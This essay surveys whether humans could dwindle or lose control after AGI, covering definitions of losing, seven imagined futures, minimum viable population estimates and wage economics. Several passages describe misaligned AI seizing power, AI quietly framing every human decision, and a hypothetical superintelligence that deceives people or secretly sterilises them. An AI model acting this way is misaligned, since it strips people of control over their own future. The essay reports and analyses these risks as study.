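# Whether Humans Could Disappear as a Meaningful Population After AGI, and What Counts as Losing or Winning

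## The scenario and the four things that could be lost

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. Much of the argument about it concerns the years around its arrival, including whether anyone will be able to control it and whose jobs it will take. There is also a dispute about the long run, when machines may do everything that people now do for one another. It concerns whether people would still exist in significant numbers, and whether that would be enough to say that things had gone well.

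In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) takes a gloomy view of whether humans could disappear as a meaningful population, asking "Are we the horses?" When engines took over the work of horses, he argues, the result was "population collapse" rather than unemployment (the number of American farm horses fell by 92%). He finds it "quite plausible" that he is "essentially a mid-twentieth-century horse". He then turns to human birth rates, writing that perhaps "we sense our obsolescence and adjust our reproduction accordingly."

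This is a conjecture, and the "perhaps" is Ferguson's own. He doesn't say how far human numbers would fall, or by when, and he offers no evidence that AI has yet led anyone to have fewer children. His earlier remarks also differ from it in important ways. In *America Is In A Late Republic Stage Like Rome*, an interview with the magazine Noema, he warned that "we risk sharing the fate of the horses", but there he was talking about people being replaced by machines. Horses still exist, he said, but are no longer the way to travel in a hurry. On the University of Chicago podcast Capitalisn't, he put the causes in the opposite order. He said that Western birth rates fell below replacement level quite a long time ago, that the species will shrink because people choose to have too few children, and that AI-enabled robots, a "new species" that would multiply very fast, may then take advantage. Someone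 could accept his claim that machines will replace people without accepting his claim that people will dwindle, or the reverse.

Ferguson takes the comparison from Matthew Lowenstein, another historian, who told the Hoover Institution that he had looked for reassurance from people close to the technology and found none. Lowenstein emphasizes dependence. Horses today depend on human generosity, and he argues that after superintelligence people would "flourish only at the pleasure of more intelligent machines". His claim is about who decides, and it could be true even in a world with ten billion people.

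### What the basic terms mean

AGI is a loose term. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) describes the stated goal of the leading AI companies as AI that can do anything a human can do, from theoretical physics to getting along in social settings. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers expect AI built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. In a talk about life after AGI, the economist Tyler Cowen said he wasn't convinced that the concept is well defined. He accepts that very powerful AI is coming but sees a continuum with no particular point where AGI begins. The exact starting point doesn't matter much for questions about the long run, because they concern a world far along that continuum.

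A more important gap in the definition is that it covers only intellectual work. Ferguson himself thinks plumbers may have better prospects than historians as long as humanoid robots struggle with simple physical tasks. It would take capable robots as well as AGI for machines to do everything that people do for one another.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at essentially every intellectual task. Bensinger and colleagues use a slightly wider definition that includes economic and military capacity, and they expect AGI to lead to superintelligence quickly. One of their reasons is that in the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Go is an easy case because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the example shows that AI can quickly surpass human level, but not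 how often it will.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system, or an institution, does what people want. The definition covers institutions because a company or a ministry can also gradually stop serving the people it exists to serve. It doesn't specify which people, and a system may do exactly what its owner wants and be a disaster for everybody else.

An AI takeover happens when AI systems themselves seize power from humans. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee whom Rodriguez interviewed in September 2025, has described one route to it, in which the United States and China race to superintelligence, developers haven't solved alignment, and misaligned AI ends up in charge. A takeover could happen without killing anyone. People could also lose their influence without a takeover, if AI replaced them in many small steps (gradual disempowerment), much as machines replaced horses.

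The word "winning" can also mislead. Ferguson quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that failing to win in AI would mean "game over". Bessent is talking about a race between countries, and companies are in a similar one. A country or company can win such a race regardless of what then happens to people in general.

### Numbers, quality of life, control and long-run value

People who argue about whether humanity will lose are often defending different things. KunYuan, who founded a small AGI research company in Singapore, makes this complaint in an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum. He writes that "humanity" sometimes means a biological population, sometimes a set of preferences, sometimes the bearers of rights or the members of institutions, and sometimes an open future. Someone may believe they are discussing extinction when they care about something else. His list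 can be reduced to four things that could be lost: numbers, quality of life, control, and the long-run value of the future.

The simplest of the four is numbers, meaning how many people there are. The worst case is human extinction, in which no member of the human lineage remains, whether or not AI does. The loudest warnings are about extinction. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, they hold that if the big AI companies succeed in building AI smarter than humans at everything, life on Earth will end. Ferguson's horses also belong under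 numbers, because a population can fall by nine tenths and still be far from extinct.

Quality of life is how well the people who exist actually live. It can rise while the population falls, or fall while the population rises. Near the end of the Capitalisn't episode with Ferguson, one of the hosts, the economist Luigi Zingales, asked whether you would rather have a miserable life while the human species survives or a very happy one while it doesn't. His co-host, the journalist Bethany McLean, guessed that most people would take the happy life, and attributed this to short-term, self-serving thinking. Her guess doesn't settle which answer is right, but the question makes sense, so population size and quality of life must be separate measures.

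Wealth isn't quite the same as quality of life either. In *Humans Were Never in Control*, Hanania (2026) quotes and disagrees with the journalist Kelsey Piper, who describes futurists predicting that GDP will rise a hundredfold or even a thousandfold in a world where most people have little to look forward to. Cowen, by contrast, thinks that for quite a long time people will have so much meaning in their lives that it will exhaust them. He expects idle people playing the flute and petting sheep only in the very distant future, if at all. Both views are guesses about how people would respond to such an economy, since nobody has lived in one.

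Control is how much people decide. Elon Musk has forecast a future with great wealth and little human control. Ferguson (2026), in *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, recounts an interview in which Musk told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, that AI would soon be able to do everything better than humans. Anyone would be able to have anything they could think of, and work would become optional, like growing your own vegetables. The Chinese columnist 数智奔流 (2026), in *赫拉利：人类不必赢过AI，但知道去哪需要智慧*, published a later conversation in which Minton Beddoes told the historian Yuval Noah Harari that Musk's ten-year forecast was that AI would far surpass people, there would be great abundance, and people wouldn't be much in control. Harari thinks AI will probably be smarter than people within ten years, but he disputes that the rest must follow. He sees a danger that people themselves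 will hand over the key decisions for the sake of efficiency, competition and convenience.

Control is also hard to observe from outside. KunYuan imagines a society in which people still click, confirm and sign everywhere, and every official record shows a human decision-maker. But by the time the human sees a question, AI has already framed it, screened the evidence and ranked the options. He calls the end of this process "subjecthood death", meaning that the species survives but no longer decides its own future.

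People can also lose control to other people. Franzen is less worried about AI killing everyone than about some humans using it to oppress, hurt and kill others. If a dictator ruled with obedient machines, nearly everybody would lose whatever say they had, even though AI had not taken over and humans were in a sense still in charge.

Long-run value is how good the whole future is, over the centuries and millennia to come. An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would cause one, but people could also survive one, for instance in a permanent tyranny. Long-run value, unlike the other three measures, is not by definition about human beings. People disagree most about this measure, because some think that a future without humans could still be good. The economist Robin Hanson, in an interview with the Info-Tech Research Group, argued for thinking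 of AIs as our descendants and for seeing their replacement of humans as possibly part of civilization's natural evolution. Successionism is the view that replacement by worthy AI successors would be acceptable or good. People who think that only human lives, or lives much like them, have value would see no value in such a future.

### Seven futures for testing the definitions

Because the four measures can change independently, it is easiest to test a definition of losing against complete imagined outcomes. The seven outcomes below are not forecasts, and this report assigns them no probabilities.

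| Future | What happens |
|---|---|
| A | Every human being is dead. AI continues. |
| B | The only people left are a few thousand, living in a reserve. |
| C | Ten billion people live very well, receive under 1% of all income and decide nothing important. |
| D | Ten billion people live in poverty beside a rich machine economy. |
| E | Everyone now alive has a long, happy life, but nobody has any more children. |
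| F | People govern and AI serves them. |
| G | Most people have become uploads (computer emulations of their own brains) or enhanced beings, and they steer their own future. |

In A, humans go extinct, but the extinction is not total because some intelligent life or AI originating on Earth remains. Bensinger and colleagues expect roughly this outcome if companies build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. B is the outcome in which humans most resemble Lowenstein's horses, which are alive because somebody more powerful is willing to keep them.

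C resembles the world of Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, which Musk credits for his ideas about AI. In them, superintelligent "Minds" rule, and humans spend their lives at play without needing to work. Ferguson finds this very unlikely, because it assumes both limitless abundance and AI whose priorities match those of the people it rules. C can be a useful test without being likely, but it has to be coherent, and a share of under 1% may sound like destitution. If the world economy grew a thousandfold, though, 1% of its income would be ten times what the whole world earns today. Shared equally among ten billion people (there are a little over eight billion now), that is about eight times today's average income. If the economy grew only a hundredfold, 1% would equal today's total, and the average person would be somewhat poorer than now. So C needs growth nearer to the top of Piper's range,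 or else much cheaper goods or much more equal sharing.

The same calculation can also produce D. If the economy still grows a thousandfold but the human share falls to 0.01%, the average person has about a twelfth of today's income. C and D contain equally many people, so a definition based only on population doesn't distinguish them.

E takes Zingales's choice to its conclusion. The description leaves out why births stop, and a reader may feel differently if everyone freely chose not to have children than if something prevented them. F has a similar gap, since "people govern" could mean that everyone governs or that only a dozen people do. G leaves open whether the uploads and enhanced beings still count as people, or as human. The Culture's citizens fall between C and G. Genetic engineering has made them physically perfect, somewhat as in G, but the Minds steer, as in C.

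The main definitions of losing disagree about B, C, E and G.

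## What would count as no longer being a meaningful population

Future C has ten billion people, far more than a remnant, so the dispute over it is about something other than population. Whether humans have disappeared is harder to judge in B, E and G, because it depends on how many people are enough and on who counts as human. Even "extinction" has at least two meanings.

### Human extinction and total extinction

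The philosopher William MacAskill distinguishes human extinction from total extinction. He counts descendant species, post-humans and uploads as part of the human lineage, so human extinction requires that they be gone too. Total extinction requires that no intelligent life from Earth remain. People could die out without total extinction if AI continued, as in A, or if another animal later evolved higher intelligence (his example is a "Gorilla sapiens" civilization).

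MacAskill made the distinction because he expected the word "extinction" to confuse people in a debate that the Effective Altruism Forum held in March 2025. Users had to say whether extra effort would do more good by reducing the chance of "our extinction" or by improving the futures in which "we survive". The forum's post, *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week*, defined "our" in a footnote as Earth-originating intelligent life. The question was therefore about total extinction, while people who fear that AI will kill everyone usually mean human extinction. The organizer later added that it would not count as extinction if conscious AIs killed all the humans and then lived good lives. On that reading, future A might not be an extinction.

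Someone who thought that nothing mattered more than stopping superintelligence from killing every human would have had to vote against prioritizing extinction, because preventing that outcome counted as improving a future in which "we" survive. MacAskill expected few people who properly understood the question to vote yes. One commenter guessed that an AI takeover would kill nearly everyone only about a third of the time. They couldn't decide how to vote without knowing whether a takeover that left people alive counted as extinction, and the organizer wasn't sure whether it did.

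MacAskill proposed splitting the question into four aims: securing any future at all, making human-controlled futures better, making AI-controlled futures better, and making human-controlled futures more likely. This removes most of the confusion, but it doesn't help with a future in which humans survive in very small numbers.

### How many people are enough

The simplest threshold is an absolute number, which forecasters need because they can't score a prediction about a "meaningful" population. Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament* describes a forecasting contest in which "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people. Jhrosenberg, one of the researchers on a later study, explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that its definition of "unrecoverable collapse" included a population that stays below one million for at least a million years. The duration arguably matters more than the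 number, since 5,000 people whose population can recover are in a very different position from 5,000 whose population can't.

A better-studied threshold is the smallest population that can sustain itself genetically. Conservation biologists work with the *effective population size*, which is the size of an idealized, randomly mating population that would become inbred, or lose genetic variation, as fast as the real one does. It is usually much smaller than the head count, because some individuals leave many offspring and others none. If the effective size is N, inbreeding rises by about 1/(2N) per generation, or about 1% when N is 50. Under the "50/500 rule", which dates from 1980, biologists treat an effective size of 50 as enough to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term and 500 as enough to keep adapting in the long term. *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time*,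 a study of chimpanzees in Guinea-Bissau, reports that later work doubled both numbers. *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a study of otters, reports that other biologists still defend the original numbers.

Converting these numbers into head counts requires another assumption, the ratio of effective to actual population size. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites an average ratio of 0.10 to 0.11 across 102 species. At that ratio, an effective size of 500 requires about 5,000 individuals, and one of 1,000 requires about 10,000. Humans may well have a different ratio, particularly if they plan their families with genetics in mind.

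Direct estimates for humans come from research on starships that would take generations to arrive, because their crews would be closed populations. *World ships* (2020) reviews the main estimates. Marin and Beluffi (2018) produced one of the lowest in *Computing the minimal crew* by simulating a voyage of 6,300 years. Earlier estimates by the anthropologists John Moore and Cameron Smith differ from each other by a factor of about a hundred.

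| Estimate by | Founding population | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | Yearly control of births, no inbreeding allowed; the model omits mutation, selection and genetic drift |
| Moore | About 80–180 | A voyage of a few centuries; young couples who have children late |
| *World ships* | About 1,000 per "village" | Several villages can travel together and exchange partners |
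| Smith | 14,000–44,000 | About 10,000 people must still be there on arrival, even after a catastrophe |

Much of the disagreement is about risk. Moore was thinking of hunter-gatherers, who survived for millennia in small bands. But those bands found partners in other bands and could move when disaster struck. Smith assumed that a sealed population would eventually suffer a catastrophe and have nowhere to go. Marin and Beluffi looked for the bare minimum and call 98 people a lower limit.

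One of the failed simulations may be more informative than the figure of 98. It limited women to about two children each, on average, and allowed births only between the ages of 35 and 40. Even a crew of 14,000 died out after about 1,300 years. When the rules let births rise whenever numbers fell and slightly widened the age range, a crew of 150 lasted the whole voyage. At least in this model, a large population that didn't replace itself did worse than a much smaller one that did.

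Keeping a population alive is much easier than running a modern society. Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, calculated that 110 people could survive on Mars without help from Earth. He compared the work survival requires with the time settlers have for it, which he put at 31.25% of their total time. Each person has less work to do in a larger group because people can share things such as a habitat or a water system. If a task would take one isolated person r hours a year, each member of a group of n spends only r/nᵃ hours on it, where a is larger for things that are easier to share. At 110 people, the settlers begin to have more time than the work requires. Salotti calls this a rough estimate, and it assumes the settlers run as few industries as possible.

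The science fiction writer Charles Stross estimated that maintaining today's technology, without necessarily advancing it, would take between 100 million and one billion people (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?*, 2010). The upper figure roughly covers the industrial populations of North America, Europe and East Asia. He based the lower figure on specialization. In the passage reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, he guesses that civil aviation alone may need half a million people, and points out that even a field with 500 experts has to train about 20 new ones a year, which requires teachers, who in turn need a university system.

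The economist John Quiggin reached a similar range from economic history. In *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation …* (2025), he notes that the rich countries of the OECD made nearly everything a modern economy needs, apart from some raw materials, and had fewer than a billion people until 1980. He also made an estimate of 600 million healthy, well-educated people, starting with a generous 400 million for the United States and adding 100 million people elsewhere who produce its imports and another 100 million who supply those producers.

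If the human population fell by 92%, as the number of American farm horses did in Ferguson's example, about 650 million people would remain. That would be either a catastrophe or a very long decline, but on Quiggin's estimate those people could still run a modern economy by themselves.

One reader of Quiggin's post guessed that good automation could reduce the number of people required to between 500,000 and a million, and with AGI and capable robots it might fall to zero. So the number needed without machine help is a poor guide to whether people would survive while the machines kept working. It is a better measure of independence, meaning whether people could carry on if the machines stopped or no longer served them. A small population is especially exposed to that risk. The calculations in *World ships* imply that a large starship would need between one replacement part every 20 seconds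 and three every second, depending on how reliable it had to be. No human crew could keep up, so even a population large enough to stay genetically healthy could depend on AI to maintain its air supply.

The last candidate is the human share of all minds. This measure applies only if some AI systems have minds, and it depends on how those minds are counted. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, used thresholds equivalent to a thousand, a million, a billion and a trillion humans. In a world of ten billion people, the human share would be 91% if digital minds were equivalent to a billion humans, and just under 1% if they were equivalent to a trillion. The experts' median estimate was that 10% of all digital welfare would come from minds that each have a greater capacity for welfare than 1,000 humans. If ten billion people lived alongside ten million digital minds, each with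 1,000 times a human's capacity, humans would be 99.9% of all individuals but have only half of the total capacity for welfare.

A falling human share is a poor test of whether humans have disappeared, because the share could fall with no change in human births or deaths. It might still matter for politics or for how a society divides its resources.

### Does a reserve count?

In B, a few thousand people live in a reserve. This isn't human extinction on MacAskill's definition, but it could be under the tournament's rule, depending on whether "a few thousand" means 4,000 or 6,000. The group would probably meet Moore's minimum population but not Smith's, and Stross's lower bound is tens of thousands of times larger.

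The objection to B must involve more than size. *World ships* lists dozens of early farming villages around the world, with an average population of about 1,100, and the people in them clearly lived in societies. They fed themselves, traded with their neighbors and married them, and could found new villages. The residents of a reserve can do these things only if its keepers let them. A few hundred people might be enough if the keepers are kind and rescue the population from the accidents that worried Smith, but even 40,000 might be too few if the keepers lose interest.

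The possibility of recovery also explains why many philosophers care so much about the last few survivors. Derek Parfit argued that the difference between losing 99% of humanity and losing all of it is far greater than the difference between peace and losing 99%, because only the complete loss rules out all future generations. A few thousand free survivors could eventually repopulate the Earth. If B's keepers never allow that, its residents are alive but most of what Parfit wanted to save is gone. B is then best described as survival without a meaningful population, even if the reserve held 20,000 people.

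### A last generation that nobody harmed

E passes every test of size on the day it begins. More than eight billion people are alive, they could run a modern economy many times over, and all of them will have long and happy lives. About 120 years later there is nobody. A threshold that looks only at the current head count would miss this until very late, so a meaningful population also has to be one that continues. (How birth rates could actually fall that far is a separate question.)

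The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes going extinct, the process or event by which humanity ends, from being extinct, the condition that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct is bad if it involves suffering or cuts lives short. In most AI disaster stories the process is horrifying and the resulting condition is permanent, so it's hard to tell which one a person objects to. In E, the process is harmless but the resulting condition is the same.

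On what Torres calls *equivalence views*, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of going extinct is bad. If everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody suffered for it, nothing bad would have happened. Jan Narveson held such a view, and Torres does too, with some qualifications. On *further-loss views*, being extinct is an additional loss, perhaps because of the happy lives that never happen or because art, science and other human projects end. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". *Pro-extinctionists*, such as David Benatar, think that being extinct would be better than continuing, though most of them oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

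An equivalence theorist still needs to know why births stopped. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone, with good arguments, that having children is wrong. If it instead deceived people or secretly made them infertile, many would lose something they wanted, and the process would no longer be harmless. Samuel Scheffler argues that knowing humanity was about to end would lead many people to despair and to stop caring about much of what they now value. If he is right, the happy last generation in E is psychologically unlikely, which makes E a worse forecast. E can still show whether somebody objects to the suffering or to the absence of people afterwards.

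Judged by numbers alone, E ends in human extinction. People who say E isn't a loss are rejecting numbers as a measure of what matters, at least for future people.

### Uploads, descendants and *Homo sapiens*

In G, most people have become uploads or enhanced beings. MacAskill's definition counts them as part of the human lineage, so by that definition G isn't an extinction and the population may be larger than today's. Someone who counts only *Homo sapiens* could conclude that the species has nearly vanished.

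Vladimir Nesov goes further than MacAskill in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, where he defines "the future of humanity" as everything, including every mind, that develops out of modern human civilization. In the distant future it might contain no biological humans and no minds at the human level, and many of its members would never have been human. He excludes sufficiently alien AIs unless the members of this future would, on reflection, endorse them as a good part of it. An AI that killed everyone therefore wouldn't qualify merely because people had built it.

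Nesov accepts a startling implication of this. In the comments, he describes a superintelligence that devotes so few resources to people that it lets them die without even uploading them. It later restarts humanity from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs posing as humans to raise the first generation. He acknowledges that this "kills the presently living humans" but says it preserves the future of humanity. On Torres's terms, the process of going extinct would be as bad as in A, but the extinction would be temporary.

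The opposing view is that *Homo sapiens* itself matters. Torres points out that two people can both say "human extinction" must be avoided while one of them is trying to create the posthuman species that the other dreads. Who has the better case depends on why humans matter. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought humans are special because they are the only creatures known to be able to take moral responsibility. An upload or an enhanced descendant could presumably do that too. Scheffler emphasizes people's attachment to particular things, such as singing, dancing, friendships and family celebrations, and their wish for these to last. Uploads might keep some of these and have no use for others, so this reason better supports preserving humans roughly as they are.

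Even if uploads count as human, they may not be the same people who were uploaded. One of Nesov's commenters says that a copy with his memories would be more like a twin brother than like himself, because it wouldn't continue his own first-person experience. If he is right, and if making an upload destroys the original brain, then the people in G who uploaded have died and left very similar descendants. If uploads aren't conscious at all, then of the billions of apparent people steering G's future, only those who kept a living brain would actually be people.

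## Whether people could lose every paid role

Ferguson's horses dwindled because people no longer needed them for work. For something similar to happen to humans, machines would first have to take over the paid roles that now support most people. That could leave people with no work, or with work that pays too little to live on. Economists disagree mainly about the second possibility.

### What happened to the horses

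The comparison long predates the current AI boom. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, the economist Wassily Leontief (1983) warned that the human role in production would shrink "just as the role of horses in agricultural production decreased" before tractors replaced them completely.

The US horse population fell by about 85% between 1910 and 1960, by the usual estimate. Kilby's *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (2007) lists 24.0 million horses and mules in 1910 and 3.1 million in 1960, a fall of 87%. Ferguson's 92% is for farm horses. The combined number of horses and mules peaked at 26.5 million in 1915, seven years after Ford began selling the Model T.

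People had earlier predicted, wrongly, that canals, railways and even bicycles would make horses obsolete. As Lowenstein explained to the Hoover Institution, railways did take over long-distance haulage, but they increased traffic so much that the extra short journeys more than made up for the lost long ones. Demand for horses kept growing until about 1920, by which time machines could do almost anything a horse could. Even then, replacing horses took decades, because it also required better farm roads, combine harvesters and trucks.

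This history weakens the common optimistic argument that machines have always created at least as much work for people as they destroyed. The same was true for horses for most of the nineteenth century, until a general substitute arrived. This doesn't prove that AI will be such a substitute for people, but a good record with narrower machines can't rule it out.

### Why comparative advantage guarantees a wage but not a living

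The standard reply is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than somebody else would. This doesn't require being better at the task. Suppose that an AI system and a person can each do one of two things with an hour:

| Worker | Engineering designs per hour | or patients treated per hour |
|---|---|---|
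| AI system | 10 | 5 |
| Person | 0.1 | 1 |

The AI is a hundred times better at design and five times better at medicine. But it gives up two designs for each patient it treats, while a person gives up only a tenth of a design. If the person treats five patients in five hours, the AI has another hour for design and can produce ten more designs. The AI's owner therefore gains by hiring the person for anything less than the value of two designs an hour. If a design sells for $100, the person can earn up to $200 an hour, even though the AI is better at both jobs.

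In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) uses this principle to argue that human labor will keep its value even if AGI can do every task. He notes that workers have received about 50–60% of all income for at least 200 years, although machines have taken over almost everything people did in 1800. Automation made goods cheaper, so people had more to spend on things that still required labor, and it gave each worker better tools. He also argues that ordinary workers have already lived through something like the arrival of AGI. Over three centuries, population growth and better transport brought them into competition with many millions of people who were better than them at every job. Their incomes rose anyway, because a brilliant engineer working on an assembly line can't also teach at a university.

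The second argument depends on brilliant people being scarce. It takes about twenty years to raise and educate an engineer, but only minutes to copy a program onto another computer. One reply to *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* pointed out that AI will make human labor essentially worthless if it is plentiful and cheaper than keeping a human alive, even if it isn't free.

The table shows why. Suppose AI becomes so abundant that the price of a design falls from $100 to $1. The numbers in the table haven't changed, so the person still has a comparative advantage in medicine and can still find work. But two designs are now worth $2, so that is the most anyone will pay for an hour of the person's time. If food and shelter cost $5 for each hour worked, the person's wage won't cover them.

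Charles Dillon argues in *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* that no law of economics ensures enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or that those jobs will pay above any particular threshold. Comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but wages also depend on how much the task is worth. Some people's work already pays less than they need, and another reply to Tabarrok noted that about a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished.

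An AI that makes designs cheap might make food cheap too, and then $2 could be plenty. The economist Noah Smith explains when this would fail in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Comparative advantage protects people well if AI is limited by something they don't need, such as computer chips, but badly if AI and people need the same scarce things, such as energy and land, because the owners of AI could then bid up the price of what people need to live. Horses had this problem even though their feed became cheaper, because they also needed stables on expensive urban land and human time to look after them, and both had more profitable uses.

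Smith is still fairly optimistic. He notes that the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that something other than energy limits the supply of computing. He also expects most governments to step in before data centers take the energy and land that people need to survive. That is a prediction about politics, which the principle of comparative advantage neither supports nor contradicts.

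### Why people might fare better than horses

A month later, Tabarrok (2025) answered the horse comparison in *What About The Horses?*, giving three reasons why people are in a better position than horses were.

His first reason is that engines were almost perfect substitutes for horses, whereas AI is an imperfect substitute for people. Two kinds of worker are perfect substitutes if one can replace the other at the same rate in every task. To be a perfect substitute for people, an AI that could do the work of ten programmers would also have to be able to do the work of exactly ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. Even people with and without college degrees aren't perfect substitutes for each other, so he thinks AI and humans probably won't be either. When two kinds of worker are imperfect substitutes, having more of one lets the other specialize and produce more.

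As Tabarrok accepts, people who produce more don't always earn more, since the price of what they make could fall faster than their output rises. He also oversimplifies the history. Horses and tractors were imperfect substitutes at first, because early tractors could plow but couldn't work between rows of growing crops. Manufacturers solved that problem in the 1920s. In the table above, AI and the person remain imperfect substitutes throughout, and the wage still falls to $2.

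Tabarrok's second reason is that people can use new technology and horses can't. A farmer with a tractor, for example, produces far more than a farmer without one. This explains a great deal about how workers fared over the last two centuries, but it is less reassuring about a world with AGI, where tractors can drive themselves and the farmer may add nothing.

His third reason is that people own AI and will spend some of the proceeds on things that other people make, whereas nobody spent the gains from mechanized farming on things that only horses could provide. The argument holds even if AI is better and cheaper at everything, as long as people still own the AI and want what other people offer.

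Tabarrok doesn't claim to have proved that wages will stay high. In his worst case, progress in machine intelligence stalls while robotics advances quickly. Fairly expensive robots with roughly human abilities would then replace many workers without making society much richer. He considers this possible but unlikely.

### How wages could fall below subsistence

Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI, argues that wages could eventually fall below subsistence, meaning the lowest wage on which a worker can stay alive. He starts from a standard equation for an economy's output:

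Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labor, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land, or anything else that is essential and that investment can't increase. The exponents a, b and c are positive and add up to 1, so doubling labor, capital and land together doubles output. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals their marginal product, which is the extra output from adding one more worker:

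wage = a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Because a is less than 1, the wage falls when L rises and nothing else changes. Barnett treats AGI as an enormous addition to L. With illustrative values of a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, the wage falls by 94% if AI multiplies the labor supply by 1,000 while capital, land and technology stay the same.

Capital would grow too, since AGI could help build it, but it might lag for some time. Barnett notes that the world's supply of computing power routinely doubles every few years, while doubling the US railroad network would be a huge undertaking. If capital eventually grows by a factor of 1,000 as well, the wage recovers most of its loss and ends up at about half its starting level. The remaining loss is due to land, which hasn't grown.

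Better technology could make up for that. In this example, wages recover completely if A doubles. AGI could do research as well as other work. Barnett expects progress of this kind to keep wages up for many years, perhaps long after AGI is widely used, but he argues it can't continue forever. If productivity grew by only 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology approaches its physical limits, adding more AI and capital to a fixed supply of land and energy pushes wages down.

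In an economy of humans alone, wages can't stay below subsistence indefinitely, because workers would die, labor would become scarcer, and wages would rise again. AGI removes this limit because it doesn't need food. Its owners can profitably add copies as long as each one earns back its running costs, which could be well below the cost of feeding a person. Barnett imagines so many AGIs that their hardware takes up enough land to make food expensive. People might then be unable to earn enough to buy it.

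In this argument, the fall in wages is more certain than its speed. With the numbers above, labor and capital would have to grow ten-billion-fold, with no improvement in technology, before wages fell to a tenth of their starting level. If land mattered more, with an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.1, growth by a factor of 1,000 would cut wages by 87%. Nobody knows the right exponent for an economy run by AGI. The equation also counts humans and AGIs as the same kind of labor, the assumption Tabarrok rejects.

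Barnett guesses that there is about a 1 in 3 chance of human wages falling below subsistence within 20 years (by 2045) and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. He bases these figures on personal judgment rather than the equation, and allows for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer humans, and a period in which people don't yet trust AGI to govern or manage. People could also live on investments, welfare or charity, so the figures are not estimates of how many will starve. He is broadly optimistic about how well people will live.

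### Wages tied to the cost of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) is more optimistic about wages but more pessimistic about labor's share of income. In his model, AGI makes it possible to do every kind of useful work with enough computing power, or compute, which is always limited but keeps growing.

He divides work into bottleneck work, such as producing energy or feeding people, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which doesn't. In his model, AI ends up doing at least part of all bottleneck work. It doesn't specialize in some bottlenecks and leave the others to humans, as comparative advantage might suggest, because the number of human workers is fixed and the tasks left to them would soon hold back everything else. Humans can work alongside AI, or do supplementary work that isn't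 worth automating.

At that point, a person's work is worth the compute it saves. Suppose the compute needed to replace an hour of an accountant's work costs $30. Employers won't pay an accountant more than $30 an hour, because compute would be cheaper. Accountants who compete directly with AI earn exactly $30, because at any lower wage employers would save money by hiring them. People in supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than it would cost to replace them, because employers would automate the work if they earned more.

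In the model, the $30 doesn't have to fall towards zero as computers improve. The cost is the amount of compute the work requires, say ten units, multiplied by the value of what each unit could produce elsewhere, say $3. Restrepo assumes that the required amount eventually settles above zero, because even the best program needs some compute to run. The value of each unit also stays above zero, because compute used for accounting can't be used for anything else at the same time.

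Better software doesn't necessarily lower the wage either. If every kind of work came to need only a tenth as much compute, one unit could replace the accountant's hour. But that unit could also produce $30 worth of goods elsewhere, so the accountant would still earn $30. If software instead improved tenfold at accounting and hardly at all at anything else, replacing the hour would cost about $3, and the accountant would have to accept that wage or find other work.

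While wages level off, the rest of the economy keeps growing. Suppose that the world's computers can initially do as much work as all its people, so that labor receives half of all income. If the amount of compute then grows by a factor of 1,000 and wages don't change, labor's share falls to about 0.1%. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second. On his highest estimate for the human brain, ten billion people together manage about 10²⁸. Labor's share would be practically zero, although nobody's wage had fallen. Today the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working, he writes, but in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". (This would also reduce workers' political leverage.)

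Wages can rise while labor's share of income falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the fall in labor's share accounted for 16% of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019. They find that further automation should raise wages in all twelve industrialized countries they studied. But in their model, once the share falls past a certain point, further declines lower wages, so the result doesn't show what would happen as the share approached zero. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines an economy close to full automation. In that model, labor income survives if technology makes the remaining human work productive enough, or if capital grows fast enough.

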